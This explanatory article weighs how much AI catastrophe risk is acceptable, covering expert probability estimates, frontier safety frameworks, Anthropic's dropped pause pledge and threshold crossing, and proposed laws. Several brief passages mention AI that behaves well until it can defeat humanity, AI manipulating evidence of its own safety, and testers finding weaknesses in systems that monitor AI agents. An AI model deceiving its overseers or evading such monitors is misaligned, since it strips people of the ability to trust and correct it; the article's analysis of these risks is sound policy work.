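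A similar argument for AI works even if we take future generations into account. Suppose that without advanced AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and that AI would halve that risk. Each year without AI then adds 0.05 percentage points of risk. Another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI itself by more than that. This seems likely while the risk from AI is several per cent, but not once it is very small.

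Companies often compare their risk with their rivals' instead. If a careful company would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time, the world is better off if the careful one wins the race. But every company can believe that it is the careful one. If five companies each think they are the safest, at least four are wrong, and by racing they all shorten the time available for safety work. The comparison is valid only if the race can't be stopped, and a treaty would try to stop it.

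### What the percentages mean

All these approaches need an estimate of the risk to compare with the limit. In September 2026, after Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, two Axios articles, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (both 2026), collected estimates by well-known people in AI. The table also includes Pichai's figure, from Whitworth.

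| Who | Estimate | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years | September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | Extinction | Reported September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | 25% in 2025 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | About 20% | "Doom" | 2024 |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 10% | Catastrophic harm | 2025 |
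| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.99% | "Doom" | Reported September 2026 |

Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, thinks that any figure is a wild guess but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Mint quotes Russell as saying that some engineers at the leading companies put the risk at 60% or 70%. Some of these people are estimating the chance that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control, so the figures don't all measure the same risk.

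Critics say that such figures aren't measurements. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* imagines a room of cardiologists who see the same scans and put a patient's chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%, which would make people doubt the doctors. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that experts can't do better. Insurers can predict house fires from past fires, and astronomers can predict an eclipse from a theory, but experts on AI have no past event that resembles extinction by AI and no such theory of superintelligence. Russell agrees that the chief executives' 25% is a "seat of the pants guess", although he uses it in his own comparison.

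Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests a way to separate ignorance from chance. Imagine a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three sides that nobody has seen. Only one side definitely has a star, so the "belief" that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

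In the same way, an expert who gives a 25% probability of extinction might have strong evidence, with a belief of 25% in extinction and 75% in survival. Or the expert might have almost none, with a belief of 0.1% in extinction and 0.3% in survival, and the remaining 99.6% representing ignorance. Both imply 25%, because the evidence for survival is three times as strong as the evidence for extinction. But the plausibility of extinction is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts how strong their evidence is on each side, as well as for a probability.

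The usual reply to the critics is that any decision relies on some estimate of the risk. A government that allows or forbids a company to build superintelligence is acting on a judgement about whether the risk is low enough, and refusing to name a figure only hides that judgement. People can't avoid judging the risk, but that doesn't make any particular judgement reliable.

The unreliability of these estimates matters more under some limits than others. Lohn cites a study in which superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction by AI before 2100. That is far lower than any figure in the table, but spread over 75 years it is still about one in 20,000 a year, or 5,000 times Russell's limit. Anyone who accepts that limit can therefore conclude that AI is too dangerous without deciding whether the superforecasters or Hinton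 are right. The choice of estimate does matter in the earlier example, where a ten-year delay had to cut the risk by 7.5 percentage points to benefit people alive today. A successful delay could easily do that if the risk is 25%, but it would be impossible if the risk is only 0.38%.

When people know very little, the answer may depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is a 1% risk of extinction and the expert has almost no evidence either way. Critics could not show that AI exceeds the limit, because the expert's belief in extinction is only 0.1%, and developers could not show that it stays below the limit, because extinction remains 99.7% plausible. Russell would put the burden on developers, as regulators do with medicines. This is reasonable when the harm would be irreversible, since a mistaken delay usually does less damage than a mistaken launch, but as Bostrom argues,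 delay can also kill people.

Breakthrough Journal wants experts to examine the specific ways AI could cause a disaster, and objects to using extinction as the test. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be unthinkable even if humanity survived it. Lesser catastrophes are also easier to study, because people have experience of epidemics, cyberattacks and wars. A limit on those risks would be useful well before anyone agreed on the chance of extinction, though it would offer little guidance on a superintelligence that behaved well until it could defeat humanity.

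Until 1975, nuclear regulators also had no method for calculating the risk of a reactor accident, so they assumed that certain severe accidents would happen and required designs that would limit the damage. They favoured sites away from cities and insisted on strong containment buildings. When they later introduced numerical goals, they used them mainly to judge whether their rules were strict enough, not to license individual plants. Google DeepMind's plan to treat its models as untrusted insiders follows the regulators' early approach of assuming failure and limiting the damage, though it doesn't cover superintelligence.

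## The standards that developers and governments apply now

Russell would like a limit on the yearly chance of extinction, but the rules that AI companies follow today rarely state a probability of anything. There are four main kinds of rule, or bar. Suppose a company is working on a model that will know a great deal about viruses:

- **A stated probability of harm.** The company may release the model only if the chance that it helps someone kill a million people is below, say, one in 100,000 a year.
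- **A capability threshold.** If the model can guide a science student through making a known weapon, the company must add extra safeguards.
- **Marginal risk.** The company may release the model if an attack would be hardly more likely than under some baseline, such as a world with only the models already on sale.
- **Proof or consensus before building.** Nobody may train the model until somebody has proved it safe, or scientists broadly agree that it is.

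AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, and some also consider marginal risk. A capability threshold determines when a company should add safeguards, but not how good they have to be. That depends on how much risk may remain, which someone still has to decide.

### What companies have put in writing

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

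Ideally, under the criteria, a company first states its risk tolerance, the largest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then sets the level of protection required for each warning sign in a model, and pauses if it can't provide that protection. Suppose a company will accept a one-in-10,000 chance each year that its model helps someone kill 1,000 people. It estimates that once a model passes a certain test of laboratory skill, the chance without safeguards would be one in 100. The safeguards must then stop 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders couldn't tell whether 99% was too low or higher than necessary.

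All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how anyone would measure them. Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governing the company's decisions | 20% | 75% |
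| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Copying rivals would help companies least with analysing and evaluating risks, the area that includes risk tolerance. This may be because they can borrow governance methods from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still new.

The scores are based on companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and a commitment raises a score whether or not it is a good one. A company with a vague framework may still behave carefully, but vagueness makes it hard for outsiders to notice when a company lowers its standards. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions as important as whether to pause development.

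Established safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues find that emerging AI practices often don't fit established risk management and may even undermine it. For example, a capability threshold describes what a model can do but not how likely people are to be harmed.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* quantifies the harm the company wants to prevent, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but not the acceptable probability of that harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm unless it has extra protection. Both frameworks also allow the companies to respond to their rivals. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released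 a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first announce the change and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

There is a good argument for considering marginal risk. If every library has a book that explains how to make a poison, a chatbot that refuses to explain it protects hardly anyone. But the baseline can move. Suppose the chance of a biological attack is 1% a year, and a rule lets each new model raise it by up to a tenth of its current level. After ten releases the chance could be 2.6%, even if every company followed the rule. If the baseline were fixed at the original 1%, the same rule would keep the chance from rising above 1.1%. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

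### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the company with the highest score, has since rewritten its framework. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would need to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstripped the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

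Anthropic described the safeguards for its early levels in detail and left the later ones mostly undefined. It promised to define the fourth level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections without fully keeping that promise. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4.

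In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had run into three problems.

First, it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

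Second, governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade them to act, but the company's own uncertainty weakened the case for action.

Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND has described a level of security that would protect a model from the most capable state hackers, but considers it "currently not possible".

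Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. The company also says the old thresholds led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One of its recommendations for the industry is that once a model crosses a capability threshold for biological weapons, the developer should make "a strong argument" that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is a test of marginal risk. To define one such threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with a fixed baseline, a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

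Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. Its commitments include publishing regular Risk Reports explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. A company that weighs risks against benefits this way can accept almost any risk if it expects large enough benefits, as Bostrom's calculation showed. But Anthropic has to give its reasons in the reports, so outsiders can criticise them.

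A board member defended the change by saying that the company should avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A pledge to pause is similarly useful because a company will be most tempted to continue when pausing would hurt it most. Anthropic dropped the pledge before it had to choose whether to pause, and it writes in the policy that a situation in which one developer pauses while less careful ones go ahead "has not yet arisen".

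### What happened when it crossed a threshold

One threshold in the July policy concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, AI improves by a factor of nine, and at double the rate it would improve by a factor of 81.

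Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its Risk Report of August 2026, said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. This isn't quite the comparison in the threshold, because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

METR reviewed the public report, a private version, and other unpublished data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had also reviewed the February report's section on automated research and said it expected Anthropic to update the public version.

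The threshold leaves much room for judgement, as events in early November showed. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon cross the threshold but hadn't found that any current model had. It also admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice that its progress was speeding up. On 5 November METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold had probably been crossed already. Also on 5 November, in a statement printed by ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would explain in the coming weeks where it stood against its policy.

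Five days later, in another amended filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and said that it wasn't relying on what it had observed in current models. The word "expect" in the policy was therefore useful, because it let the company give a warning without waiting for proof. But METR's estimate was so uncertain that a company wanting to delay could have defended the conclusion that it hadn't met the threshold.

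Anthropic's policy allows it to continue after crossing the threshold. It plans to start ambitious security projects, keep central records of all important AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. Its recommendations for the industry at this threshold are much stricter. A developer should show that even its own chief executive couldn't misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, and should allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence of their safety.

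Anthropic also said in the early November filing that it didn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. It was considering changing its policy so that people would stay in control of that work.

Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in the safeguards as well as in the August report. METR's *Updates* list two exercises in 2026 in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside a company, first Anthropic and then OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times.

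A simpler gap appeared in the August report, where Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not covered chats by its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as more serious than the report's better-known finding, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI had risen from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had correctly decided that its models needed the filters, but it did not apply them to a large group of users. Neither a better threshold nor a stricter risk tolerance would have prevented that, though regular reporting did reveal it.

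### Laws and proposals

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which, according to Stelling and colleagues, requires them to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, requires each company to write down its criteria for accepting a risk. The company must sort risks into measurable tiers, defined mainly by capability, and allow a margin of safety. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Each company therefore sets its own capability thresholds but has to justify them to a regulator.

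California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The law may reward vague frameworks, because a company that promises little has little to violate. The fine is also small compared with Anthropic's revenue. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts that revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

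Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a tougher law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside tests and let independent evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would therefore depend on a capability threshold. If developers need three months to find and fix a model's faults, the wait would allow one round of repairs at most. The government would also need a threshold for blocking training, since an official would have to decide how much risk was too much.

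In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This is the fourth kind of bar, and it puts the burden of proof on developers.

Consensus doesn't require proof. Scientists broadly agree that flying is safe, although nobody has proved that the next flight won't crash. They could in principle agree that a superintelligence was safe enough because several imperfect measures had made the risk very low. They now disagree so widely that the ban would have no foreseeable end. When it ended would also depend heavily on who decided whether the consensus was broad enough, since a few determined optimists or pessimists will probably always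 remain.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill, which hasn't become law, would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The list of traits works as a capability threshold, but a model that crosses it becomes illegal instead of needing more safeguards, so it matters more that the threshold is in the right place. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use, while a narrower list might miss the first dangerous system. Anthropic struggled to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold in biology even with full access to them, and a regulator would face the same problem when deciding whether a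 model is illegal.

### Why competition pushes the bar down

A company that adopts a safeguard spends time and money on it, but much of the benefit goes to everyone else. A company that sets itself a strict limit may therefore lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

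In its policy, Anthropic gives a reason beyond its own profits for not pausing alone. If a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

The strength of this argument depends on the company's lead and the length of the pause. A company that is six months ahead can spend three months on safety work and still be in front. If its lead is one month, the same pause puts it two months behind. The argument is therefore weakest for a clear leader, although a leader may not know how far ahead it is, because its rivals keep their best models private. The leader's progress may also make its rivals hurry. If a model is likely to cause a catastrophe, a company shouldn't release it merely because a rival might soon release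 something as bad.

Companies also gain from speed in ways unrelated to safety. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's securities filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. In his reading, the company will unilaterally accept independent evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Anthropic aims to follow its stricter recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Conditional promises like this avoid the danger of pausing alone, but they don't guarantee a pause. Suppose three companies each promise to pause if the other two do. All three could pause, but they could also race for years without breaking their word, because each is waiting for the others. To get from racing to pausing, they would need to stop at the same time and be able to check that the others had stopped.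 Anthropic thinks the best way to apply its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.
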